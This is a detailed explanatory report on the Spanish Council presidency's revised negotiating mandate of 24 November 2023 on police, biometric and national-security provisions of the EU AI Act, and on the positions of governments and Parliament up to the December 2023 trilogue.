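# The Spanish presidency's revised Council mandate on police and national-security exemptions in the EU AI Act, November–December 2023

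## What Council and Parliament wanted before the mandate, April 2021 to November 2023

In November 2023 Spain asked the other governments of the European Union for a revised mandate on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It wanted permission to compromise with the European Parliament over police and security uses of AI by offering changes to the position the governments had agreed a year before. Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the governments sit, from July to December 2023. The member state that holds the presidency chairs the Council for six months and negotiates for all the governments. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

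The first part of the proposed mandate is document 15688/23, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency sent it to the governments' ambassadors on 24 November, marked for limited distribution. The news outlet Euractiv reported on it, and IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations enter critical stretch* (2023) relayed the report to privacy professionals three days later. Little time remained to reach a deal, because the last negotiating session of the year was to open on 6 December and Parliament faced elections in 2024. Council and Parliament still had not agreed on when police may scan faces in the street, or on whether a government can exempt an AI system from the law by invoking national security.

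### Trilogues, mandates and the status of a system

Parliament and Council must adopt the same text before a Commission proposal becomes law. Their negotiators work out that text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament and Council must then formally approve it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

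Because of that last step, the presidency cannot concede at will. It negotiates alone, but a deal that gives away too much can fail in the Council, where it needs a qualified majority (at least 55 per cent of member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population). The governments therefore set limits in advance. For the AI Act, they did so in the general approach, the Council's formal position. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, cleared it unanimously on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December 2022. Whenever Spain wanted to go beyond those limits, it had to return to Coreper, and it had already obtained changes on 14 July, 29 September and 20 October 2023. In the autumn, Spain made its requests by sending delegations a note to ask whether they had "flexibility" on particular points, with a table of the three institutions' texts side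 by side. Green rows marked wording that was ready for confirmation, and red rows marked wording that still needed a political decision.

Much of the dispute was about whether a given use of AI should be banned, classed as high-risk or excluded from the Act. Article 5 of the drafts listed the banned practices. Annex III listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, law enforcement and migration control, which are lawful but carry duties. The Council of the European Union's *Digital files* (2023), a presidency overview of 16 November, names duties on risk management, safeguards for data sets, automatic logs, information for users and human oversight. An excluded system falls outside the Act, so neither the bans nor the duties apply to it.

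Law enforcement exceptions free police, and often border authorities, from particular duties, while the system remains classified as high-risk. One exception concerned the "four eyes" rule, which requires two people to check a biometric match before anyone acts on it. A national-security exclusion is much broader, because a government that can classify a use as national security escapes even the bans in Article 5.

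### The positions of 2021, 2022 and 2023

| Use of AI | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time biometric identification in public spaces | Ban for police purposes, with three exceptions | Same ban, wider exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions |
| Post biometric identification | High-risk | High-risk, with law enforcement exceptions | Ban, unless a judge first authorises a targeted search over a serious crime |
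| Predicting offences by individuals | High-risk | High-risk | Ban |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk in policing and border control | As the Commission | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education |
| Biometric categorisation | Duty to inform people | As the Commission, with a wider police exception | Ban on sorting by sensitive or protected traits |
| National security | No exclusion; only purely military systems fall outside | Excluded, along with military and defence uses | No exclusion |

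Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. It is "real-time" when the system works on live images and "post" when it works on recordings. The Commission proposed to ban real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless police strictly needed it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in the 32 categories of offence covered by the European Arrest Warrant, provided that the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each use needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, though in urgent cases police could begin before requesting it. Each member state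 could decide in national law whether to allow these exceptions.

The governments kept this structure but loosened it. In the general approach, they dropped the word "imminent" from the second purpose and added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. They extended the third to other specific offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. In the covering note to ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the ambassadors presented the changes as clarifying when such use is strictly necessary, but the changes went further than that. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported at the time that prisons and border control areas would no longer count as public spaces, and that officers could use such systems to identify a person who would not or could not give a name during an identity check. The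 governments tightened one rule by requiring police who had started without authorisation to request it without undue delay, and to stop at once if they did not get it.

Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament (MEP), made the main objection to exceptions of this kind. According to heise online, he argued that they would justify permanent and widespread facial surveillance, because thousands of victims, threats and suspects are wanted at any time. If he was right, requiring a judge to approve each search would do little to keep the exceptions rare.

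In June 2023, Parliament voted to remove all three purposes, along with the paragraphs on authorisation and national opt-in. Its amendments, later published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so that the ban would bind companies and other public bodies as well as police. The whole package passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

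Parliament would have allowed police to search stored footage only with prior judicial authorisation and where strictly necessary for a targeted search connected to a specific serious offence that had already taken place. MEPs defined those offences by reference to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The presidency soon pointed out a weakness in this definition. The article covers crimes with a cross-border dimension, so it includes corruption but not murder.

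Parliament's remaining bans would have restricted police work considerably. Its ban on predictive policing covered risk assessments of individuals or groups based on profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour, and extended to administrative offences. Its ban on biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by bodily data) exempted only approved therapeutic uses with the person's consent. MEPs also wanted to ban facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. The Council, by contrast, had removed three law enforcement and border uses from the high-risk list: deepfake detection by police, crime analytics (searching large data sets for patterns of offending) and checking whether travel documents are authentic.

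The institutions disagreed most sharply over national security, because the Commission had not mentioned it. Its proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council's clause excluded any system to the extent that it was sold or used for military, defence or national-security activities, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The Act would not cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service, or an ordinary commercial product once such a service used it. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the clause to the wishes of a number of member states. Parliament added no such exclusion.

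### The October trilogues and the landing zones

Spain first tried to settle national security as a separate issue. On 25 September 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023, 13157/23), it asked the ambassadors whether the Council could move towards Parliament's position. It suggested what it called a minor alignment with the Data Act, a law on access to data that the two institutions had already agreed on. The trilogue of 2 and 3 October discussed the AI Act's scope but did not reach agreement on it. Negotiators also postponed discussion of the high-risk uses in biometrics and law enforcement so that they could deal with them alongside the bans.

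For the next session, on 24 October, the presidency prepared "landing zones", which were outlines of possible compromises without legal drafting. They form the second half of Annex II to document 13921/23 of 17 October, another Council of the European Union paper titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under the proposed package, Parliament would give up most of its new bans, those practices would be classed as high-risk instead, and the EU might gain some oversight of how police used them.

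The presidency was ready to accept narrower exceptions for real-time identification than either the Commission or the Council had proposed. The search for victims would cover only abduction, trafficking in human beings and the sexual exploitation of women and children. Threats would again have to be "imminent". Critical infrastructure would count only in cases of serious disturbance, such as a loss of energy or water supply that harmed many people. The list of offences would shrink from 32 to 16, but would still include arson, sabotage, and racism and xenophobia alongside terrorism, murder and rape.

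These limits came with a list of possible safeguards, "cumulative or alternative". Each use might need a judge's authorisation. Governments might have to notify the Commission of their national rules within 30 days and report regularly, perhaps twice a year, on approvals and refusals, the number of people on watch lists and the error rate. The Commission could open infringement proceedings over systematic abuse. These safeguards addressed worries about misuse, but the presidency offered nothing to meet Parliament's formal position that no such use should happen.

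Its ideas on the other practices ran as follows:

- **Post identification.** Police would need no authorisation for initial general checks or for the first identification of a perpetrator. A court or an independent authority would have to approve the tracking of a known individual across several public places. As an alternative, police would merely notify the supervisory authority of each use.
- **Emotion recognition.** Either a limited ban in all four of Parliament's sectors, with medical and safety exemptions, or a ban in workplaces and education only.
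- **Biometric categorisation.** A ban on sorting by political opinion, religious belief or sexual orientation, unless the trait had a direct link with a specific crime or threat.
- **Predictive policing.** A ban only where authorities restricted someone's rights solely on the strength of an AI prediction, without human supervision.
- **Scraping of facial images.** Acceptance of Parliament's ban, to which delegations had already shown themselves open.

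The presidency wanted to keep nearly all the Council's law enforcement exceptions but offered to compromise on two. Police and border authorities would register their high-risk systems after all, either with limited information in the public database or in a non-public part of it. AI components of the EU's large justice and home affairs databases would have to comply with the Act by a final date.

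For national security, it suggested a sentence closer to the EU treaties, under which the Act would be "without prejudice to the competences and responsibility of the Member States", in line with EU law. The alternative was wording based on the Data Act. The suggested sentence differs substantially from the Council's clause in the general approach, which removed systems from the Act according to the purpose of their use. A clause on competences protects a government's responsibilities, and the words "in line with EU law" would give courts a basis for reviewing whether a given use falls within them.

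At the October session, negotiators agreed on how to decide whether a system is high-risk, but not on bans, police use or national security. The presidency later told the ambassadors that the two sides had further explored possible compromises. IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), drawing on Euractiv, reported no substantial dialogue on bans and law enforcement. These accounts differ more in tone than in fact, and negotiators still had all three issues to settle in December.

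### The rapporteurs' counter-proposal and Parliament's red lines

Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, the co-rapporteurs who had steered the Act through committee. In mid-November both spoke at a data protection congress in Brussels. Tudorache told IAPP that Parliament's position on biometric identification had not changed, and Benifei said that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement". Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights* reported the same message from Benifei on 15 November, along with his remark that Parliament wanted an agreement and felt the urgency.

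The paper the two circulated later that month was more flexible than the speeches. Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’* places it days after Germany, France and Italy agreed a common position on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that were the autumn's other main dispute. According to Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section*, the rapporteurs now accepted exceptions for targeted searches for specific victims of listed serious crimes and for locating suspects in those crimes. Their paper listed AI polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk, but only where law enforcement used them directly and in line with EU and national law.

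The rapporteurs also dropped crime analytics, deepfake detection and the forecasting of migration trends. The Council had already deleted the first two from the high-risk list and the presidency had suggested deleting the third, so the rapporteurs were evidently removing them from that list too. Every AI application in border control would be high-risk except the verification of travel documents.

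Before Spain put its text to the ambassadors, Parliament's negotiators had given up June's absolute ban on real-time identification. The length of the list of crimes and the strength of the safeguards remained open. The rapporteurs still could not be sure of support from their colleagues, most of whom, according to Digital Watch, opposed more flexibility for police.

Parliament was firmer on three other points. Digital Watch reported that all its political groups favoured a restrictive approach to national security, and the presidency told the ambassadors on 24 November that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the Council's wording. MEPs also insisted on a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the user of a high-risk system examines its effect on people's rights before using it. The general approach contained no such duty, but the presidency considered some form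 of it "absolutely necessary" for a deal, according to the Council of the European Union's November note. In emergencies, the Council wanted authorities to be able to permit a high-risk system for reasons of public security before it had passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Parliament wanted a judge to authorise any such exception, which the presidency called unacceptable to the Council.

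Tudorache called 6 December "the last date" and said Parliament had reserved the whole day and, if needed, the night. Spain had little to offer at that meeting without fresh consent because, as it acknowledged to the ambassadors, the member states had shown "very limited flexibilities" on the bans.

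## What the Spanish presidency proposed on 24 November 2023

Spain sought that consent in its 465-page text of 24 November. In a nine-page covering note, the presidency listed twelve topics for the December trilogue and put questions to the ambassadors on six of them: testing high-risk systems in real conditions, the fundamental rights impact assessment, the bans, the law enforcement exceptions, national security, and emergency use of systems that had not passed their conformity assessment. The rest of the file was a table that set the presidency's wording for the disputed provisions beside the three institutions' positions.

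According to the covering note from the Council of the European Union, the presidency had consulted the governments' officials on this wording between 9 and 23 November, in meetings and through questionnaires, and had addressed most of their concerns.

The public learned of the document from Euractiv's *Spanish presidency envisages landing zones on law enforcement in AI rulebook*, which reported that the first half of the mandate had been sent out on Friday and would go to the ambassadors the following Wednesday. The full text is now on the Council's document site. The presidency also issued a corrigendum, which the Council lists in a note of 28 November. That note and one other made up the second half of the mandate, which covered general-purpose AI, governance, fines and similar matters. The ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States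 approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*.

### Real-time identification in public spaces

Article 5 of the 24 November text banned real-time identification only for law enforcement, as the Commission and the Council had wanted. Parliament's extension of the ban to companies and other public bodies was gone. Police could still use the technology for three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or the sexual exploitation of women and children;
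- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a specific and imminent attack, if it was a terrorist one or would probably disrupt critical infrastructure seriously;
- to locate or identify a person for a criminal investigation, a prosecution or the enforcement of a sentence, if the offence was on a list in a new annex and carried a maximum sentence of at least four years.

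Spain raised the general approach's threshold for listed offences by a year and removed the provision covering other offences with longer sentences. Because the threshold depended on national criminal law, the same offence could still qualify in one country but not in another.

The new list had 13 entries: terrorism; murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; the unlawful seizure of aircraft or ships; drug trafficking; trafficking in weapons, munitions and explosives; trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials; trade in human organs and tissue; crimes that the International Criminal Court can try; and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these. The October note from the Council of the European Union had listed 16 offences. Spain removed racism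 and xenophobia, armed robbery, arson and sabotage, and added the seizure of aircraft and ships. It kept drug trafficking, which is much more common than most of the other offences, so the new list would probably have reduced the number of possible searches by less than the drop from 16 to 13 suggests.

The third purpose also covered more than searches for suspects. The Commission had written "a perpetrator or suspect", but Spain kept "a natural person" from the general approach. That wording did not rule out searching for a witness, and it expressly allowed police to look for convicted people who had not yet served their sentence.

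Spain added a condition that police could use the system only "to confirm the specifically targeted individual's identity". This partly met Breyer's objection about permanent surveillance, because it seems to exclude scanning a crowd against a general list of wanted people. However, the condition is hard to reconcile with the second purpose, since police trying to stop an attack may not know whom they are looking for.

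### A kidnapping suspect at a station

Suppose police want to arrest a suspected kidnapper when he passes through a railway station. Under the 24 November text, the search would run as follows.

1. The country must already have a law that allows such searches and covers kidnapping. Its government must notify the Commission of that law within 30 days of adopting it.
2. Police check that kidnapping, which is on the list, carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in their country.
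3. They complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in a non-public part of the EU database.
4. They send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. That body may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications satisfy it that the search is strictly necessary and proportionate. It must consider the harm that could follow if police did not use the system, and the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned, which would include the other travellers.
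5. Police run the system for no longer, and over no wider an area, than is strictly necessary. The cameras compare passing faces with the suspect's picture. Spain kept the Council's exception from the "four eyes" rule, so a second person would not always have to check a match before officers acted on it.
6. The use goes into a national reporting system, without sensitive operational data.

In an urgent case, police could begin at step 5. If they learned at 10:00 on Monday that the man would board a train at 10:20, they could switch the system on at once. They would have to request authorisation without undue delay and within 48 hours, which presumably means by 10:00 on Wednesday. They could complete the rights assessment and registration afterwards, also without undue delay. If the authority refused, police would have to stop immediately and delete all results and outputs.

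The 48-hour deadline applied to the request, but Spain set none for the authority's answer. The proposal also left unclear what would happen to an arrest police had already made based on a match, or to evidence they had found on the person arrested.

Police could avoid the authorisation by waiting until the evening and running the same picture against the station's recordings. That would be post identification, for which Parliament had demanded a judge's approval. Spain instead required police to notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the Act. This was weaker than either of its October options, authorisation or notice of every use. The November wording referred to "the deployment of such systems", so one notice per system would apparently have been enough, however many searches police ran with it. National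 law could be stricter and, according to the October note, might already require a judge's approval for searches aimed at one person.

The November text also required less reporting on real-time searches than the October note, which had called for detailed reports twice a year. Each government would report to the Commission once a year, including the number of judicial decisions, and the Commission would send an annual report to national data protection authorities. The text dropped the public version suggested in October. Because either a court or an administrative authority could approve searches, a country that used only administrative approval could arguably report no judicial decisions.

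### Parliament's other bans

In the covering note, the presidency offered Parliament a trade in which the Council would accept some of Parliament's new bans in a limited form, and the practices that stayed legal would count as high-risk.

| Practice | Ban that Spain accepted | What stayed legal as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping facial images to build databases | Parliament's ban, unchanged | Nothing within the scope of the ban |
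| Emotion recognition | In workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | All other uses, including policing and border control |
| Biometric categorisation | Sorting by political opinion, union membership, religious or philosophical belief, sex life or sexual orientation | Sorting by other sensitive traits |
| Predicting offences by individuals | One narrow use | Most predictive policing |
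| Post identification | None | All uses |

The high-risk label was a concession for biometric categorisation, and for emotion recognition outside policing and border control, because the general approach had not classed either as high-risk. The governments had already accepted the label for post identification, so they conceded nothing there.

Spain's proposed ban on categorisation covered more traits than the three it had named in October. It still left out race, ethnic origin, sex and age, although the October note had listed them among the characteristics that EU law protects. Police could have sorted people by a banned trait if it had "a link" with a specific crime or threat, whereas the October note had required a direct link. In October, the presidency had given politically motivated crimes and religious hate crimes as examples. In such a case, police could have used software to sort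 people in video footage by their apparent religion, subject to the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement.

The ban on predictive policing would have stopped very little. It covered the use of AI to predict that a person would commit a crime, "based solely on the output of that system, infringing fundamental or civil rights". An officer who also used their own judgement could argue that the decision was not based solely on the software. The word "infringing" narrowed the ban further. The presidency's October wording had referred to authorities restricting rights, which can be lawful. An infringement is unlawful by definition, so the November wording came close to banning only what was already illegal. The presidency was open about wanting a narrow ban, noting in the table that predictive policing would remain high-risk "in most cases".

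### The police exceptions

The presidency proposed to retain almost all the Council's law enforcement exceptions, arguing that police must be able to keep using AI in their "vital work". Several of these exceptions covered sensitive operational data from police work. Users of high-risk systems did not have to include it when they reported risks and serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities, manufacturers did not have to collect it when they monitored how their systems performed after sale, and national authorities did not have to share it with one another or with the Commission. This would stop a software company from learning about a live investigation. But some faults, such as a false match that leads to a wrongful arrest, may show up only in that data.

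Police would not have to tell people that they were using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them if the law permitted the use for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Governments could appoint either the data protection authority or the national body that already oversaw the police to supervise them under the Act.

Spain offered concessions on two exceptions. Police, border and asylum authorities would have to register their high-risk systems, which the general approach had not required, but in a secure non-public section of the database and with less information than other users had to provide. Supervisors could see which systems police were using, but journalists and defence lawyers could not. AI components of the EU's large justice and home affairs databases would have to comply with the Act by the end of 2030. Parliament wanted them to comply within four years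 of the Act's entry into force, or by 2028 if it took effect in 2024 as planned.

In the emergency rules of Article 47, Spain kept the Council's provision that a market surveillance authority could permit the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment was complete. In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities could start using the system without that permission, provided they requested it during or after the use without undue delay. Spain did not add the 48-hour limit that it had written into Article 5.

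Spain offered control by the Commission instead of the judge's approval that Parliament wanted. The original proposal had included this control, but the governments deleted it in 2022. The national authority would inform the Commission and the other member states of each authorisation. They would have 15 days to object, and the Commission could then rule that the authorisation was unjustified, in which case the national authority would have to withdraw it. Unlike a judge's approval, the Commission's review would take place after the system went into use. The Commission would also have less information than a judge, because the national authority would not have to pass on sensitive operational data about police activities.

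Police could also test unfinished systems on the public. The ambassadors had already discussed this in October, when the Council of the European Union set out several safeguards. The market surveillance authority had to approve each test, but its approval would count as given if it did not reply within 45 days. Tests were limited to six months, which the developer could extend once, and police tests would be registered non-publicly. The people involved normally had to consent, but if asking for consent would make a police test impossible, the developer had to ensure that the test did them no harm. The November proposal added a requirement that the developer also delete their data afterwards.

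### The lighter rights assessment

The presidency described its version of the fundamental rights impact assessment as "relatively light and easy to comply with". Parliament had wanted users of nearly all high-risk systems to carry out an assessment. Spain limited the requirement to public bodies and private companies that provide services of general interest, which are services that a government has placed under specific public service obligations. Police forces, as public bodies, would have to do one.

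An assessment would describe how the authority meant to use the system, how often and for how long, which vulnerable people the system might harm, how staff would oversee it, and what they would do if something went wrong. The authority could rely on the manufacturer's information and reuse earlier assessments. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. Spain dropped Parliament's six-week consultation with equality bodies, consumer groups and others, along with the duty to publish a summary.

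Spain's version also dropped Parliament's rule that a user who could not work out a detailed plan to reduce the risks had to refrain from using the system. This deletion was less visible but probably mattered more. A police force that identified a serious risk to people's rights would have to record and report it, but the assessment itself would not prevent the force from using the system.

### The split national-security clause

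The general approach defined the exclusion by activity, so whether the Act applied to a system depended on what someone was using it for. The presidency told the ambassadors that it understood how important this exclusion was to them, but it proposed splitting the clause in two because Parliament would not accept the wording.

Military and defence uses stayed outside the Act on the same terms as before. For security, Spain borrowed wording from the Data Act, which Parliament had formally approved on 9 November, according to the Council of the European Union (2023). The new wording provided that the Act "shall not affect the competences of the Member States" over public security or national security. It also protected any entity a member state had entrusted with tasks in those fields.

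A competence is a power to act, in this case a state's power to decide how to protect itself. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union already makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Under a clause that protects this competence, the Act still applies by default. A government that wants to escape one of its rules has to show that the rule would interfere with the state's competence, and a court can disagree. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. The general approach would have weakened that argument, because the EU legislature itself would have placed national-security activities outside the Act.

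An intelligence service might buy software for building a database of faces scraped from the internet. Under the general approach, both the sale and the use would fall outside the Act because their purpose was national security. Under Spain's clause, the ban on scraping would apply unless the service could show that the ban interfered with the state's competence. The seller would be in a weaker position, because it could invoke the clause only if the state had entrusted it with a security task, and having an intelligence service as a customer might not be enough.

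Spain's clause went further than the general approach in another respect, because it added public security to national security. Public security is a broader term that can include ordinary policing. Read literally, the new wording would let any police force argue that the Act must not affect its work, even though Article 5 and much of Annex III exist to regulate police. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave those provisions with so little effect, but governments would have an argument that the general approach did not give them. Spain had also dropped the words "in line with EU law", which were in its October suggestion and would have helped courts review such claims.

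## How governments and Parliament responded, up to the deal of December 2023

The ambassadors discussed Spain's text on 29 November. Most of what is publicly known about that meeting comes from minutes obtained by the journalists' collective Investigate Europe. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings and spoke to people who had attended the negotiations. Their report, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, quotes short passages and names only governments that wanted more freedom for the police, so it is better evidence of what those governments demanded than of how the Council as a whole divided.

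### Pressure from governments and the police

When the ambassadors cleared the general approach on 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, the governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France. Together the nine countries have more than 40 per cent of the EU's population, and governments representing more than 35 per cent can block a law in the Council. These statements were not votes, and some of the nine might have accepted a weaker clause to save the Act. Even so, Spain could hardly drop the exclusion without risking the whole deal.

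On 15 November 2023, the French delegation added an economic argument, warning that without wider use of the technologies, companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". Nine days later, on the day Spain sent out its text, the French government wrote to the Council about sorting people by belief. It said it was "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" who expressed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The presidency's October note had already contained an exception of this kind, so it did not originate with the French paper.

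At the meeting on 29 November, according to Maggiore and colleagues, governments pressed for changes on several points:

- **Bans.** Denmark's ambassador said that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line.
- **The crime list.** France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted police to be able to use real-time identification for more offences. Several states asked for dozens more, which would have brought the list back to roughly the 32 categories in the Commission's proposal.
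- **Prisons and borders.** Greece, which also favoured a longer list, "demanded an explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from any ban. The governments had already agreed in 2022 that such places were not public spaces.
- **Predictive policing.** Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban.

The eight countries that wanted a longer crime list have about 35 per cent of the EU's population, so they were nearly able to block a deal on their own.

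Spain had its own interest in predictive policing. Its ambassador had told colleagues in October that the practice was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and Maggiore and colleagues report that only Spain and the Netherlands admit to using it. This makes Spain look less like a neutral broker in proposing the very narrow ban in the 24 November text. However, the Council had agreed unanimously in 2022 to treat predictive policing as high-risk, so a presidency with no stake would probably also have offered Parliament little.

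Police forces had also lobbied the governments. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states and linked to the innovation laboratory of Europol, the EU's police agency. According to an internal document obtained by Statewatch, the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The document lists changes concerning the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the exceptions for law enforcement, including the exception from publishing which systems police use.

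Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, and governments with strong interior ministries might have wanted the same changes anyway. But the claim is specific, and part of it fits the drafts, because the general approach exempted police from registering their high-risk systems. Police chiefs had also openly asked for exemptions in a statement of May 2022.

### The ambassadors' answers and the open letter

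The ambassadors were willing to compromise on some of Spain's six questions. *AI Act’s COREPER mandates, CRA final agreement* (2023), a Euractiv newsletter reposted by the Portuguese consumer-law blog apdc-direitoconsumo, reports that they were flexible on the fundamental rights impact assessment, testing in real conditions and emergency use before a conformity assessment, but "much less keen to concede" on national security and the bans. The concessions they accepted were mostly procedural, such as requiring police to complete a form or allowing the Commission to review an authorisation afterwards. They resisted concessions on the questions that decided whether police could use a technology at all.

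On the same day, 16 civil society groups wrote to the governments, according to EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. They called for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, full public accountability for the riskiest systems, and no "arbitrary exemptions" for national security, migration control and police.

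In the letter, which Access Now's *Council of the E.U. risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) reproduces in full, the groups argued that partial bans were likely to "legitimise rather than limit" surveillance. A government that wanted facial recognition in stations could present the list of exceptions in an EU law as approval of the practice. Spain's text partly addressed this concern by allowing no real-time search until a country had passed its own law and by letting countries set stricter rules, but these safeguards depend on national parliaments being willing to refuse authorisation. The groups also objected that secret registration would make oversight of police and migration authorities "practically impossible". They overstated the problem, because supervisory authorities would still have seen the entries.

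Despite the letter, the ambassadors approved the mandate two days later, including its second part on foundation models, Agence Europe reported.

### The trilogue of 6–8 December

The negotiators met at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and paused at 1 p.m. on Thursday. They resumed at 9 a.m. on Friday and reached a deal shortly before midnight. Agence Europe counted more than 37 hours of talks.

The negotiators dealt with foundation models first, and Parliament's approach largely prevailed. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were already exhausted when they turned to the bans at 6 a.m., after a night of talks. They then had about seven hours before the pause to negotiate the chapter on which the two sides were furthest apart.

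The Council asked Parliament to settle that chapter as a package. IAPP (2023), citing Euractiv, described the offer as "extremely close to the Council position". According to Eunews' *Non bastano 22 ore* (2023), the offer would have let police profile people by race, politics or religion if there was a link to a specific threat. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the document "an absolute disgrace".

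The offer divided Parliament's side. Henning wrote in *The Member States' Wish List*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org that drew on Euractiv's reporting, that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the social democrats in Parliament, seemed to have supported the Council's demands for at least part of the talks. García Pérez's party governed Spain and wanted the Spanish presidency to end with a success. Benifei, also a social democrat, opposed the demands. The disagreement therefore split his political group as well as the two co-rapporteurs, who had drafted a joint counter-proposal only weeks before.

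Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that they and the Council's team spent Friday examining proposals in separate rooms, with technical meetings in between. The Council was willing to accept a longer list of bans, but to concede as little as possible where a ban affected security. Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee reported for Reuters that biometric surveillance was the critical sticking point and that, according to one person involved, the outcome depended on it.

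Campaigners wrote again while the talks continued, this time to all three institutions. Seventy groups and 34 individual experts signed the letter, which urged the institutions not to "trade away our rights" (Amnesty International, *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators*, 2023).

### The text that Parliament received

Henning published the full text the Council had presented during the trilogue, under the heading "Prohibitions – final deal". It is probably the package that Euractiv and Eunews described, since it contains the exception for profiling by race, politics and religion. The text was stricter than the 24 November version in some respects and looser in others.

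| Provision | 24 November text | Trilogue text |
|---|---|---|
| Security clause | Protects states' competences over public security and national security | Protects competences over national security only |
| Military and defence exclusion | Covers systems so far as they serve military or defence activities | Covers systems so far as they serve exclusively military or defence purposes |
| Ban on biometric categorisation | Does not cover race; makes an exception for traits with "a link" to a crime or threat | Covers race; requires a "direct link" and data necessary to establish it |
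| Ban on predictive policing | Covers predictions based solely on a system's output that infringe rights | Covers opening a criminal investigation solely because of a prediction |
| Real-time identification to prevent attacks | Terrorist attacks and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, if imminent | "Genuine and foreseeable" terrorist attacks; no separate ground for infrastructure |
| Crimes that justify a real-time search | 13 | 19 |
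| Authority that approves a real-time search | Court or independent administrative authority | Judicial authority only |

The six additions to the crime list were computer crime, environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, arson, sabotage, and trafficking in cultural goods. Robbery, arson and sabotage were restored from Spain's October list, and the other three were new. The change fits what France and its allies had asked for on 29 November, although no published document shows that their request caused it. Some additions are hard to justify as reasons to scan faces in a street, because a hacker or a dealer in stolen antiquities may be a serious criminal but is seldom an immediate danger to passers-by.

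The 24 November text had classed sorting people by race as high-risk but had not banned it. The trilogue text added race to the ban, with an explicit exception that would have let police sort people by race where it had a direct link with a specific crime or threat. Henning presented this change as a wish by the member states to classify people by race, although it restricted police more than the earlier text had.

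The new wording also addressed the French example of the badge. Spain's November ban had covered "categorisation systems" in general, which could have included software that looked for political symbols on clothing. The ban in the trilogue text covered only biometric categorisation. A badge is not a bodily feature, so police could argue that searching for one fell outside the ban and did not need the exception.

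Two of the bans also became narrower, though less visibly. In November, Spain had proposed banning both the sale and the use of systems that sort people by sensitive traits or recognise emotions at work or school. The trilogue text banned only their use. Companies could have kept selling such software in the EU, and the authorities would have had to catch each employer or school that misused it.

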